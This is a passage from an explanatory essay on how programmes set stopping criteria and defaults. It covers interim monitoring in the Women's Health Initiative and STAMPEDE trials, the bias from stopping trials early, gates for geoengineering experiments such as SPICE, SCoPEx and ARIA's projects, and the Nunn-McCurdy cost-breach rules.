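The planners also expected hormones to act slowly, so they gave early events little weight in the monitoring statistics. The weight rose from zero to full over three years for heart disease and over ten for cancer. In August 1998 another trial, of women who already had heart disease, reported extra heart trouble in the first year on the same hormones. The initiative's own data showed signs of a similar pattern, but the weighted statistics were insensitive to it, so the board asked for unweighted figures as well.

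By early 2000 the unweighted z-values for heart disease and stroke had both passed 1.96 in the harmful direction. The index had crossed its boundary, but no single disease had crossed its own. The board kept the trial going, and in 2000 and again in 2001 it had the investigators tell participants about the increased risks. Members of the board recall spending several years considering what to recommend (Wittes, Barrett-Connor and colleagues, 2007, *Monitoring the randomized trials of the Women's Health Initiative*).

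At the tenth look, on 31 May 2002, the z-score for breast cancer was −3.19, past the boundary of −2.32, and the index stood at −1.62. The board recommended stopping the trial. The Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators (2002) published the results, which covered an average of 5.2 years of follow-up, that July in *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women*.

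| Outcome | Women affected, hormones (of 8,506) | Women affected, placebo (of 8,102) | Difference per 10,000 women per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 164 | 122 | 7 more |
| Stroke | 127 | 85 | 8 more |
| Blood clot in the lung | 70 | 31 | 8 more |
| Invasive breast cancer | 166 | 124 | 8 more |
| Colorectal cancer | 45 | 67 | 6 fewer |
| Hip fracture | 44 | 62 | 5 fewer |
| Any event in the global index | 751 | 623 | 19 more |

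Death rates in the two groups were almost the same.

Part of the dispute that followed was about statistics. The rate of breast cancer was 1.26 times as high on hormones as on placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.59. Adjusting for the repeated looks widened the interval to between 0.83 and 1.92, which is compatible with no effect. The evidence still crossed a strict boundary because the monitoring statistic gave less weight to the early years, whereas the published figure averaged over the whole period. Women on hormones had fewer breast cancers than women on placebo in the first two years (37 against 47), but more than twice as many in the fourth and fifth years (74 against 34). The weighting therefore strengthened the evidence on breast cancer, though it had weakened the evidence of early harm to the heart. Anderson and colleagues defend reporting the simpler figures on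 grounds of transparency.

A longer-lasting argument is about which women the results apply to. The participants were 63 years old on average, and two-thirds were 60 or over. The Writing Group thought the findings would probably hold for healthy women across the trial's age range. Later subgroup analyses suggested that women who start hormones close to menopause may face different risks, an idea known as the timing hypothesis. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, a recent review, treats this hypothesis as important for interpreting the trial. The trial was not designed to test it, and stopping early left fewer events in every age group for such a test.

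Critics also objected to what the index left out. A commentary published by MDedge pointed out that the trial excluded women with severe hot flushes, so relief from them, the most common reason for taking these hormones, never counted as a benefit. The index was reasonable for the trial's purpose, which was to decide whether healthy women should take hormones to prevent disease, but a woman with severe symptoms couldn't use it to judge whether the pills were worth the risk. It also gave a hip fracture the same weight as a heart attack. The planners agreed on such judgements before the results came in, which protects them from the charge of tailoring the index to the results, but somebody with different values could still reject those judgements.

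The decision also affected an Estonian hormone trial, whose researchers had planned to finish giving treatment before the American results arrived. The early announcement came half a year after they finished recruiting, and *Experiences of a long-term randomized controlled prevention trial in a maiden environment* reports that it had a big influence on their work. A trial's boundaries cover only its own data, so a long programme also needs a trigger for important results from elsewhere.

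The initiative's parallel trial of oestrogen alone continued until 2004, when its sponsor ended it because of a higher risk of stroke. The sponsor's other reason was futility, since continuing was unlikely to show either the hoped-for protection of the heart or a rise in breast cancer.

### STAMPEDE: dropping and adding treatments

The Women's Health Initiative used preset rules to decide whether a trial should continue. STAMPEDE, a British and Swiss trial for advanced prostate cancer, used them to manage a changing set of treatments while it recruited patients from 2005 to March 2023. It enrolled almost 12,000 men, according to NCA Research's *Landmark cancer trial ends recruitment*.

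It began with six groups, or arms. Men in the control arm received standard hormone therapy, and men in the other five received it with one or two further drugs. After a pilot stage to check safety, each of these five arms had to pass three interim tests to keep recruiting. The interim tests used *failure-free survival*, the time until the cancer progressed, a blood marker for it rose sharply, or the patient died of it. The final test used overall survival.

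The thresholds are hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 0.75 means that events happen at three-quarters of the rate in the control arm. Sydes, Parmar and colleagues (2012), in *Flexible trial design in practice*, set out the design:

| Stage | Outcome | Events in the control arm that start the analysis | Hazard ratio needed to continue | Chance that a useless treatment passes this test alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
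| 1 | Failure-free survival | 114 | Below 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | Failure-free survival | 215 | Below 0.92 | 25% |
| 3 | Failure-free survival | 334 | Below 0.89 | 10% |
| 4 | Overall survival | 400 deaths | Final test | 2.5% |

The early tests are lenient because, with so little data, a strict test would reject good treatments along with bad ones. A treatment that achieves the target ratio of 0.75 has a 95% chance of passing each interim test and an 83% chance of succeeding across all four stages, compared with 1.3% for a useless treatment. James, Sydes and colleagues (2012) explain why the tests use an earlier outcome in *Celecoxib plus hormone therapy versus hormone therapy alone for hormone-sensitive prostate cancer*. A treatment that lengthens life will probably delay progression first, so one that fails to delay it isn't worth pursuing. The rules would, however, wrongly drop a treatment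 that lengthened life without delaying progression.

The number of events in the control arm alone triggers each analysis, so staff can track the count and forecast the date of the next review without learning whether any treatment is working.

At the second analysis, in 2011, the anti-inflammatory drug celecoxib missed the threshold, with a hazard ratio of 0.98 when it needed 0.92. After two years, 51% of men were free of progression both with and without the drug. There was no clear evidence of harm, so a team without a rule could easily have asked for another year. The monitoring committee recommended closing both arms that contained celecoxib, and the trial's steering committee agreed on 6 April. Staff had disabled allocation to those arms by that afternoon and emailed every hospital by the end of the day.

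They could act so quickly because they had prepared. Months earlier, the committees had met to discuss imaginary results. The staff had drafted several versions of the patient leaflet and obtained a letter from the regulator confirming that dropping an arm was part of the approved design, so no new approval was necessary. They had therefore done most of the work counted in the lead time $L$ before the review. Mossop and colleagues now recommend that all such trials discuss simulated results beforehand, so that a committee that disagrees with a rule finds out before the real analysis.

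The rule would have been harder to follow in a closer case. At the third stage, an arm with a hazard ratio of 0.90 could be dropped even though it appeared to cut failures by a tenth. Liang's students tended to carry on after near misses. STAMPEDE's committees had the advantage that the consequence of missing the threshold was set out in writing and several other treatments were available to patients.

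To add a treatment, the team required a sound biological case with strong evidence of activity, and enthusiasm among investigators. The drug had to be licensed or close to it, and its manufacturer had to be willing to take part. The proposal then had to pass independent peer review, as a new study would. The new arm had to address a question that would still matter when the results arrived, and it could not take so many patients that the existing comparisons failed to finish. The trial had room for another arm because it was recruiting about 700 men a year against a target of 500.

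Abiraterone, a newer hormone drug, was the first addition. The team began talks with its manufacturer in March 2010, and that July the main funder arranged a review of the proposal. Approval depended on the results of a separate trial in more advanced disease. The arm opened in November 2011 with the same thresholds as the original ones. The team compared patients in the new arm only with control patients who joined after it opened, because standard care had changed since 2005. Abiraterone improved outcomes for men whose cancer had spread, according to *Abiraterone acetate plus prednisolone with or without enzalutamide*, a later analysis of two of the programme's comparisons.

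Adding treatments raises the chance that the programme endorses at least one that doesn't work. *Adding new experimental arms to randomised clinical trials* uses STAMPEDE to examine the effect on error rates. If ten ineffective treatments each had a 1.3% chance of being declared a success, the chance of at least one false success would be up to 13%. Ten separate trials would carry a similar risk, and nobody would ask their organisers to adjust for one another. But someone judging the programme by all its recommendations would want to know the combined figure.

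Regulators have been drafting common rules for trials that change as they go. In June 2025 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which aligns drug regulators' requirements across countries, endorsed a draft of *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials*. *ICH releases E20 guideline to assist sponsors in designing adaptive clinical trials* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that the draft calls a design adaptive only if researchers plan the modifications in advance and base them on accumulating data. The American regulator issued the non-binding draft for comment in September 2025 as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials*. According to RAPS's *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20*, drug companies welcomed most of the draft but objected to having to justify an adaptive design, which they thought would take more effort than justifying a conventional one. Their objection is reasonable,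 because choosing a design with no interim rules also has consequences, and under such a design men would have kept receiving celecoxib.

### What stopping early costs

A trial that stops early for benefit tends to exaggerate the benefit. A treatment crosses the stopping boundary partly because it works and partly because chance has favoured it up to that point. The blood-pressure trial exaggerated the benefit in this way, with an estimate of 4.7 mmHg that would have shrunk to 2.8.

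*Sequential methods and trial protocols* includes a simulation of the problem in which the true effect was 0.35 and each trial had up to ten looks under Pocock's rule. Among the trials that crossed the boundary, the average estimate was 0.53, about 50% above the true effect.

Bassler and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, looked for the same effect in real trials. They compared 91 trials that had stopped early with 424 that had addressed the same questions without stopping early. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. For example, if the others found that a treatment cut deaths by 20%, the stopped trials would typically have found a cut of 43%. The gap was widest among stopped trials with fewer than 500 events, and it persisted even when trials had a formal stopping rule.

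Trial statisticians replied that this comparison overstates the bias. If lucky trials stop early, the trials that run to the end are disproportionately unlucky, and their estimates are too low. In the simulation, trials that never crossed the boundary averaged 0.23, well below the true 0.35, so comparing the two groups makes the exaggeration look much bigger than it is. A fairer test pools all the trials and weights each by its size. Small trials that stopped early then count for less, and in theory the bias disappears as the number of trials grows.

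That defence works for a field with many trials of the same treatment, but it is weaker for a patient or health service relying on a single trial that stopped early, because that trial's estimate is still probably too high. Planners can reduce the bias by using O'Brien–Fleming boundaries, which seldom stop a trial before it has substantial data, and by setting a minimum number of events before any stop for benefit. The bias also affects trials that stop for harm, so the breast cancer figure from the Women's Health Initiative may be somewhat too high. It matters less in that case, because the board's task was to protect the volunteers, and a precise estimate would have required exposing more of them to the risk.

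### What the method needs

All these calculations require an outcome defined in advance, many comparable cases, and a comparison group that shows what would have happened without the intervention. The Women's Health Initiative had 290 breast cancers to analyse when it stopped, and STAMPEDE waited for 114 events in its control arm before making its most lenient decision.

The beetle team's divers can inspect a thousand lilies, but the lilies all share one lake and one dry summer. For calculating error rates, they are closer to a single case than to a thousand. With twenty similar lakes, which few river authorities have, the team could release beetles into ten chosen at random and calculate how often its threshold would raise a false alarm.

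Other programmes couldn't calculate the error rates of their thresholds even with more money. A defence ministry building a new submarine can measure its cost precisely, but it has no matching submarine built under different management for comparison. A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses may go decades without an escape, so it has almost no escapes to count. AI developers can test a model on thousands of tasks and calculate the error in its score, but they have no series of past disasters from which to judge which scores are dangerous. Researchers who want to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight have no second, untreated atmosphere for comparison.

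## Setting criteria when harms are rare or disputed: geoengineering research

A team can run an experiment hundreds of times without an accident and still know little about how likely an accident is. Suppose each trial has the same chance $p$ of causing harm, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ trials in a row cause none is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate of harm that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this chance at 5% and solve for $p$:

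$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If n trials cause no harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 harmless trials, the bound is therefore about 1%. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 harmless trials, or about 47,000 trials if one of them causes harm.

Few programmes that could do serious damage will ever run that many. ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling* describes five outdoor experiments that the agency, a British public funder of high-risk research, is supporting. If all five cause no harm, the exact version of the formula rules out only rates of harm above 45%. Nobody thinks the true rate is near that high, but five harmless experiments would add almost nothing to that confidence, which comes from the small scale of the experiments and from what physicists already know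 about seawater and fog.

The formula can also understate the risk, because it assumes that the trials are alike and that somebody would notice any harm. A hundred small releases are weak evidence about the effects of one large release, and harm that takes ten years to appear won't show up in a two-year record. People who write criteria for this kind of work therefore use proxies, such as how much material a team releases, how long the effects last, what models predict, or whether the neighbours agree. Each proxy needs an argument connecting it to the harm, and others can dispute that argument.

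Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting more sunlight into space. The best-known proposals are to spray reflective particles into the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do, or to spray sea salt into low clouds over the ocean to brighten them.

Most of the research uses computer models. POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing from the UK Parliament's science office, puts small outdoor releases at between one kilogram and one ton of material. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991, which cooled the planet by about half a degree for two years, released about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide. A test millions of times smaller can show whether a nozzle works, but not how full-scale use would affect the monsoon.

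### How research gets locked in

The US National Academies' *Reflecting Sunlight* (2021) proposed that any national programme of solar geoengineering research should have *exit ramps*, meaning criteria and a procedure, agreed in advance, for ending a line of research. The National Academies, which advise the federal government on science, were worried that after a funder has renewed a grant for a few years, both the funder and the researchers expect the next renewal, whether or not the work has made meaningful progress.

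Research in every field sometimes continues after it has stopped being useful, but the National Academies considered this especially troubling in geoengineering. Geoengineering research exists to answer particular questions about whether a method is feasible, safe and acceptable, so work that no longer bears on those questions wastes money. Funding might also continue for a method that the public has already rejected, and a research community that depends on the work may come to want the technology used.

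They suggested three remedies and called none of them perfect. A funder can give projects fixed terms and set milestones in advance that they must meet to continue. It can give researchers a warning period, for example by announcing that the money will stop in a year unless they reach certain objectives. Or it can commit to ending some existing projects every year. Applicants should know about any such rule before they apply, and reviewers should preferably oversee several kinds of research so they can compare more promising approaches with less promising ones.

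Fixed terms change the default so that funding ends unless somebody makes the case for more. A warning period mainly eases the problem of salaries by giving staff time to find other work, but it also gives a team a year to argue that it has nearly succeeded. The yearly cut is the most unusual of the three because it needs no threshold. Reviewers only have to rank the projects, which they can do even when nobody can say how good a project must be to continue. But they can end up cutting a good project in a strong year and keeping a poor one in a weak year, and a ranking can never show that the whole field should stop.

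All three depend on a funder that wants to bind itself. More than two-thirds of American funding for this research came from private sources between 2008 and 2018. POST reports that commercial and philanthropic sources supplied over $60 million worldwide in 2025 alone, out of roughly $340 million from all sources since 2007. A company that hopes to sell cooling has little reason to set conditions for ending its own research.

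### Six checkpoints for brighter clouds

Diamond, Gettelman and colleagues (2022) worked the idea out for marine cloud brightening in *To assess marine cloud brightening's technical feasibility*. A cloud reflects more light when its water is spread over more and smaller droplets. In marine cloud brightening, ships would spray salt particles to give the water more places to condense. Pollution from ships' funnels already has this effect and leaves bright streaks visible in satellite images.

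Diamond and colleagues list six *checkpoints*, which are areas of physical science where researchers need satisfactory answers before anyone can call the method viable.

| Checkpoint | What research must show | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Particles | Sprayers can make salt particles of the right size and get them up to the clouds | The range of conditions in which this must work |
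| Local response | Clouds do not react in ways that substantially offset the brightening | How much offset is substantial |
| Susceptible clouds | Clouds that respond to salt are common enough, for long enough, to affect global temperature | How much cooling is enough |
| Detection | Instruments in space can measure the brightening in time for operators to adjust | How many years is in time |
| Ecosystems and coasts | Added salt and altered sunlight do no unacceptable harm to marine life or coastal communities | What harm is unacceptable |
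| Distant weather | Unacceptable effects elsewhere, such as changed rainfall in the Amazon, are highly unlikely | Which regions count, what harm, and how unlikely |

Several of these checkpoints could fail for specific reasons. If the particles are too small or too numerous, the cloud can evaporate faster, and if they are too large, it can rain out. Spray also loses buoyancy as it evaporates, so it may not reach the cloud. Researchers have only computer models for assessing the last checkpoint, and Diamond and colleagues say the models are not yet adequate.

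Research on all six checkpoints would proceed at the same time, and a failure at any one would end all of it. This is logical if every checkpoint is necessary. Work on a nozzle would be wasted if the method would dry out the Amazon, and a strict rule stops a team from offsetting a bad result on rainfall with a good one on particles. But having six checkpoints also increases the risk of a false alarm. If each had a 5% chance of wrongly failing a workable method, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 26%. Diamond and colleagues would also reassess the checkpoints continually, and without error rates nobody can correct for the repeated assessments as trial statisticians do.

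They allow one exception. If susceptible clouds turn out to be too rare to cool the whole planet, a smaller, regional programme could continue, because there may still be enough of them near places that are particularly sensitive to heat, such as coral reefs. This seems sensible, since protecting a reef is a different and easier goal than cooling the Earth. However, they don't specify how small the remaining programme should be, and the exception lets a team that fails at its original goal carry on with a lesser one.

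The larger gap is in the table's last column. Diamond and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds, and the decision that a programme has crossed one, will need broader discussion among scientists, policymakers and other stakeholders.

A checkpoint without a threshold may not commit anyone to anything. For example, earlier studies suggest that a statistically reliable signal could take anywhere from years to decades to detect. If a team established that detection would take fifteen years, a supporter could call that acceptable for a technology that might run for fifty. A critic could say that fifteen years of spraying would amount to deployment, whatever the team calls it, and the checkpoint would give neither of them a reason to back down.

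It does prevent researchers from later claiming that detection doesn't matter, but it sets no date for the decision and names nobody to take it. The programme stops only if "the research and policymaking communities" decide that it should, so if they disagree, it continues. The consequence is severe, but no number triggers it, so the likely result is much the same as for Liang's business students, whose number had no consequence attached.

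The argument for waiting is that any threshold chosen in 2022 would have been close to a guess, and that physicists have no special authority to decide which regions count as vulnerable. But people who set a threshold after seeing the results can fit it to them. The fixed terms that the National Academies suggested would help prevent this. A funder could pay for five years of work, after which the programme would end by default unless a named panel had agreed on and published a threshold for every checkpoint. The panel would still be guessing to some extent, but it would have to do so before the decisive experiments.

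### The SPICE balloon

British research councils had already tried a different kind of gate. In 2010 they funded SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), a project to study whether spraying particles into the stratosphere could work, what it might cost and what damage it might do. Most of the work took place indoors, but one part was an outdoor test of delivery equipment. A balloon would hold up a one-kilometre hose, and the team would pump a small amount of water through it to see how the tether behaved. A working system would need to reach a height of about 20 kilometres.

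The councils required a milestone review, or *stage gate*, before the test. An outside panel met in June 2011 to apply five criteria. It was satisfied that the team had identified the risks and managed them to an acceptable level, and that the test complied with the relevant regulations. The other three criteria were still pending. To meet them, the team had to communicate the project's nature and purpose clearly, describe possible applications and impacts along with a way to review them, and have mechanisms for understanding the views of the public and other interested groups. That September the councils postponed the test so that the team could do this work.

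Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo (2013), in *Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research*, report views on a balloon test from 29 interviews with campaigners, scientists and others, and from a workshop with 15 participants. People agreed to a surprising degree that the balloon posed no direct environmental risk. They also agreed that it was contentious and deserved more discussion. "The purpose was the problem," one of them said. They worried that the test would bring the technology closer to being used.

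A patent application for the balloon technology, filed before the project began, made this worse. It named two SPICE researchers as inventors, although neither held the rights. For some interviewees, the application explicitly tied the balloon to geoengineering, when it might otherwise have been just a balloon in the air.

In May 2012 the team cancelled the test, though the indoor work continued. Stilgoe and colleagues attribute the cancellation to gaps in the governance of such research and uncertainty over intellectual property.

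The panel never failed the project at the gate. The funders postponed the balloon test and the researchers cancelled it, partly because of a patent that none of the five criteria mentioned. The gate probably mattered mainly because it delayed the test. Without it, the balloon might well have flown in the autumn of 2011, before most of the interviews and before the team had reason to reconsider. A review can have a large effect through such a delay, but a funder couldn't count on the next team to reach the same conclusion.

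The criterion about public views required only mechanisms for understanding what people thought, so a team could meet it and still go ahead against nearly everyone's wishes. The interview evidence is also limited. The organisers looked for constructive critics, and Stilgoe and colleagues warn against treating the results as representative of the public. Watson led SPICE, so the account comes partly from a participant.

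### When the criterion is whether people agree

Harvard's SCoPEx (Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment) was the next prominent attempt. Its team planned to release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon in the stratosphere and measure how the dust behaved. The team first wanted to fly the balloon over northern Sweden in June 2021 to test its equipment, without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous Sámi people, objected that nobody had consulted them. In March 2021 the project's independent advisory committee recommended suspending the flight until the team had engaged with the Swedish public, and Harvard suspended it. The university ended the experiment in March 2024 without having flown it.

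ARIA's £56.8 million programme has got further. ARIA's *Programme oversight and governance* (2025) lists two people involved in the earlier disputes as members of the programme's oversight committee: Stilgoe, and Shuchi Talati, who co-chaired the SCoPEx committee.

The programme's physical rules are fairly strict. A team can't release toxic material, and an experiment's effects must either disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible. The 24-hour limit is a good proxy because a team can measure whether it has been met. It also makes stopping worthwhile, because any remaining effects disappear within a day of a halt, whereas the beetle team's halt left thousands of beetles in the lake. The "fully reversible" criterion is looser because it has no time limit.

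| Experiment | Planned size | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Thickening sea ice, Canada | 0.1 square kilometres at first, later 0.5 to 1 | First season complete, another in preparation |
| Brightening clouds over the Great Barrier Reef | Similar methods to the British spray test | No outdoor test with ARIA's money by June |
| Seawater spray, UK | Bursts of five to ten minutes at first | Early planning, no outdoor test before 2028 |
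| Electrically charging fog, UK | About a football field | Early planning, equipment tests this winter and the experiment next winter at the earliest |
| Exposing mineral dusts to the stratosphere | Milligrams, in a container that returns to the ground | Early planning, country undecided |

In April, *Exploring Climate Cooling* (Symes, 2026), by the agency's programme director, reported that the last three were still choosing possible sites and that no British site had been confirmed. By June, according to ARIA, only the sea-ice team had carried out an outdoor experiment with the programme's money. The team pumps seawater onto the ice in winter, where it freezes and may help the ice last longer into summer. The Brazilian newspaper Estado de Minas reported in *Um plano experimental quer engrossar o gelo marinho do Ártico* (2026) that the pumps ran for 1,080 hours and thickened the ice by up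 to 50 centimetres, compared with 30 to 32 in earlier seasons. It gives the test area as about 450 square metres. ARIA planned to start with an area more than 200 times as large, so the newspaper may have the area wrong or be describing only part of the work.

Before ARIA pays for an outdoor experiment, the oversight committee asks whether it has enough scientific value, whether its design sufficiently minimises risk, whether the team has engaged enough with local people, and whether anyone has thought enough about the wider consequences for society. None of these criteria has a numerical threshold. The committee then advises ARIA's chief executive, who makes the decision. ARIA's *Programme oversight + governance* says the chief executive will publish the advice and explain any departure from it, and that the agency will put an experiment on hold if local support is insufficient.

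This last rule makes public acceptability a trigger with a default, which SPICE never had. The sea-ice experiment tested the rule. In a letter of 9 December 2025, the ARIA Oversight Committee (2025) recommended approval, provided that ARIA confirmed the teams had complied with the law and with Indigenous rights, and that engagement with local communities continued. The committee also urged ARIA to make its best effort to obtain consent from two larger Inuit organisations, the Inuit Circumpolar Council and Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami. If they had not consented by the start date, ARIA "could consider postponing".

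The committee's reasoning closely resembled the objections to SPICE. It accepted that the experiments were small and controlled, but pointed out that one participant, the start-up Real Ice, describes its mission as proving and scaling up ways to restore sea ice. Another participant, a research centre, wants climate repair projects that others can roll out within five to ten years. Inuit well beyond the test sites therefore had an interest in what came next.

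ARIA's *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASi) outdoor experiment series* (2025) records that the chief executive, Ilan Gur, approved the funding nine days later. He was satisfied that the two communities where the work would take place, Cambridge Bay and Qikiqtarjuaq, had given their free, prior and informed consent. He told staff to do their very best to consult the larger organisations before the experiment started, aiming to build consent with them over time. The experiment began in January.

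Gur acted within the rules and met the committee's main conditions. The committee had suggested seeking consent and perhaps waiting for it, but ARIA required only an effort to consult before the start. The phrase "could consider" left Gur free to make that choice. He also commissioned an independent legal assessment, and if it found a shortfall, the programme team would review the experiments. ARIA states more firmly in its public description that no outdoor experiment goes ahead until such an assessment has found it safe and compliant.

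Most of the disagreement was about whose consent counted. The team had met the criterion if "local" meant two Arctic communities, but not yet if it meant the Inuit as a people. Choosing the population here has the same effect as choosing the threshold in a clinical trial, and ARIA could have made that choice before there was an experiment to approve. A tighter rule would specify which bodies must consent, what counts as consent, and what happens if one of them doesn't reply. It would limit the agency's freedom somewhat and give each named body something close to a veto. Some people would object to that, but they could raise their objections before the pumps arrived.

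ARIA says that the sea-ice team will next expand its experiment to between five and ten times its starting size if the communities are supportive, and that environmental monitoring will ensure a halt if any unexpected impacts appear. That trigger is broad and its consequence is clear, but somebody will have to decide what counts as unexpected. A list of expected effects drawn up beforehand would make that much easier.

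ARIA has also changed its rules. The spring 2025 version, *Programme oversight and governance*, had no clause refusing to fund experiments that break the law or violate Indigenous rights, but ARIA had added one by August. Under both versions, the committee could refuse an experiment the first time a team asked, but the chief executive could overrule a second refusal. ARIA's current summary refers to recommending improvements but not to a power to refuse. The summary may just omit detail, but anyone relying on that power would want to check that the committee still has it.

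### Too much research, or too many gates

Some critics think that no criteria can make this research safe, because they see the danger as the technology working. In 2022 a group of academics began campaigning for an international non-use agreement, under which governments would ban outdoor experiments, grant no patents and refuse to fund development. Stilgoe and colleagues cite an older warning from the philosopher Dale Jamieson that research often leads to development without anyone stopping to reflect.

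The six checkpoints for cloud brightening end the research if the method fails. They don't address the critics' fear that the method will pass all six and somebody will then use it without international agreement. By then the results would be public, and ending the research could not withdraw them. POST's contributors were concerned that no dedicated, binding international framework governs even the research.

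The usual reply is that ignorance is dangerous too. The ARIA Oversight Committee's *A note on the announcement of Exploring Climate Cooling R&D Creators* (2025) argues that any decision, including a ban on these methods, should draw on as much information and as many perspectives as possible. Symes adds that current policies point to at least 2.8 degrees of warming, and that a government facing it might rush to use an untested method. These arguments make a reasonable case for modelling and laboratory work, but they are less convincing as a promise that evidence will guide the eventual decision. ARIA's *Who decides?* (November 2026) describes two studies it funded on how such decisions might be made. In these studies, politics, strategic competition and sovereignty tended to drive the negotiations, and participants often overlooked the scientific experts.

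Other critics have the opposite complaint, that gates like these block harmless tests. The SPICE balloon would have sprayed water, and the Swedish flight would have released nothing. In 2013 Edward Parson and David Keith, one of the scientists behind SCoPEx, proposed two physical thresholds. Governments would ban experiments above the higher one, where the effect on the environment would be discernible, and researchers could proceed freely with experiments below the lower one. A team could quickly check its plans against both, and small tests would no longer be treated as a decision on geoengineering as a whole.

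Stilgoe and colleagues reply that the public will not find such thresholds credible. They argue partly that people will disagree about where to set them, but this is a weak objection because it applies to every threshold. Their better argument is that the interviewees never objected to the balloon's size, so a size limit could not have reassured them.

But researchers can avoid a gate that judges purpose by describing their purpose differently. Stilgoe and colleagues mention E-PEACE, an outdoor experiment on cloud formation from about the same time as SPICE. It was clearly relevant to geoengineering, but its researchers called it climate science, and it avoided some of the attention SPICE received. Diamond and colleagues' exit ramp has the same weakness, since it ends only research "specific" to cloud brightening, and much of the work on their checkpoints is also ordinary cloud physics. If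 only honestly labelled geoengineering research gets a long review, researchers will learn to label their work vaguely.

Funders could reduce the conflict by asking about purpose earlier and less often. A funder could debate whether a line of research should exist before funding the programme, and again before each large increase in scale. Between those points, it could approve tests below a published physical limit on safety grounds alone. SPICE did this in the wrong order, because the councils funded the project before the panel asked what it was for. Under this approach, the Saami Council might still have objected to an empty balloon, as it was entitled to, but it could have made its case when Harvard was deciding whether to begin, instead of three months before a flight.

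## Deciding what happens by default: cost limits in defence and space programmes

A funder that pays for five years of cloud research and then stops unless a panel agrees to continue has made stopping the default. In most programmes, funding continues by default until someone with enough authority ends it, although nobody chose that arrangement.

The default applies whenever the people in charge disagree, run out of time or can't tell what the evidence means. As with the beetle team, it also determines who has to make the case. If a programme continues unless stopped, its critics have to argue for stopping it, and they often need data that only its staff hold. If it ends unless renewed, the staff have to argue for renewal, and gaps in those data count against them.

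Suppose a review panel overturns a default only when it is at least 70% sure that it should. If programmes continue by default, the panel will stop one only if it puts the chance that the work is worth finishing at 30% or less. If they end by default, it will renew one only if it puts that chance at 70% or more. For every programme in between, the outcome depends on the default. If the panel needed to be only 55% sure, the outcome would depend on the default only between 45% and 55%.

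Ending a programme by default makes sense when continuing could do lasting damage, or when the programme would be easy to restart. It is a poor choice when stopping by mistake would do more harm than continuing by mistake. If work on a submarine stops halfway, for example, the unfinished vessel is useless and the welders will find other jobs. A hostile minority can also end the project just by delaying the vote on its renewal.

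A default also matters less if it is easy to override. American law makes termination the default for both defence and space programmes after a large cost overrun. The defence secretary can keep a weapons programme going by signing a certificate, whereas a space project can continue only if Congress agrees.

### The Nunn-McCurdy Act, step by step

Congress passed the Nunn-McCurdy Act in 1982, after large overruns on the Black Hawk helicopter and the Patriot missile. The act covers only the biggest weapons programmes. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) gives the usual cutoff as $300 million for research or $1.8 billion for procurement, in 1990 prices.

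The indicator is unit cost, which officials calculate in two ways. One divides the total cost of development, procurement and construction by the number of units, and the other divides only the procurement cost. A programme breaches the limits if either figure rises far enough above an earlier estimate.

| | Growth over the current baseline | Growth over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant breach | 15% | 30% |
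| Critical breach | 25% | 50% |

The original baseline is the first approved estimate, normally set at the start of full development, called Milestone B. The current baseline is the latest approved revision. Meeting any one of the four thresholds counts as a breach.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, last updated in 2016, describes how cost breaches are handled. Programme managers report unit costs every quarter, and must report at once if they have reasonable cause to suspect a breach. A senior official in the army, navy or air force then decides whether there is one. If there is, the Pentagon must notify Congress within 45 days, explain the increase, and name the people responsible for controlling costs. The law requires nothing more after a significant breach.

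After a critical breach, the defence secretary must find the root cause and estimate the cost of finishing the programme as planned, finishing it with changed requirements, or buying something else. Since 2009 the secretary must then terminate the programme unless he or she certifies four things within 60 days of a further cost report to Congress:

- The programme is essential to national security.
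- The Pentagon's head of cost assessment has found the new estimates reasonable.
- The programme is a higher priority than those that will lose money to pay for it.
- Its management can control further cost growth.

A certified programme still loses its earlier milestone approval, and its managers must restructure it to deal with whatever caused the overrun. Until it wins approval again, they need special permission to sign new contracts.

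The burden of proof is still light. The secretary is judging a programme that their own department chose and has defended to Congress, and nobody outside the department has to agree. Only the second condition depends directly on a cost estimate, and an overrun of any size would not by itself make a weapon inessential.

### Why Congress added a second baseline

Suppose the navy plans to buy patrol drones at $20 million each. Officials may revise the current baseline at certain points, including at milestone reviews, at the start of full production and after a breach. In this example they revise it after each new estimate.

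| Year | New estimate per drone | Current baseline | Growth over current baseline | Growth over original baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $22.9m | $20.0m | 14.5% | 14.5% | No breach |
| 6 | $26.2m | $22.9m | 14.4% | 31% | Significant breach |
| 9 | $30.0m | $26.2m | 14.5% | 50% | Critical breach |

Until Congress added the original baseline in its defence act for fiscal 2006, only cost growth over the current baseline counted towards a breach. Under that rule, the drone's cost would have risen by half without anyone having to report a breach. Five rises of 14.9%, each followed by a revision of the baseline, would have doubled the price. Such *re-baselining* can hide an overrun even if every revision has a good reason. When the new rule took effect, 11 programmes that had been within the limits had significant breaches.

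The 2006 change left a gap because officials can revise the original baseline too after a critical breach. If the secretary certifies the drone in year nine, its new baseline may be $30 million, and the next critical breach would come at $37.5 million, 88% above the first estimate. Some reset is reasonable, because a restructured programme measured against an abandoned plan would be in permanent breach. But officials could publish the first estimate beside each new one so that members of Congress could see the whole increase.

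### How often the default takes effect

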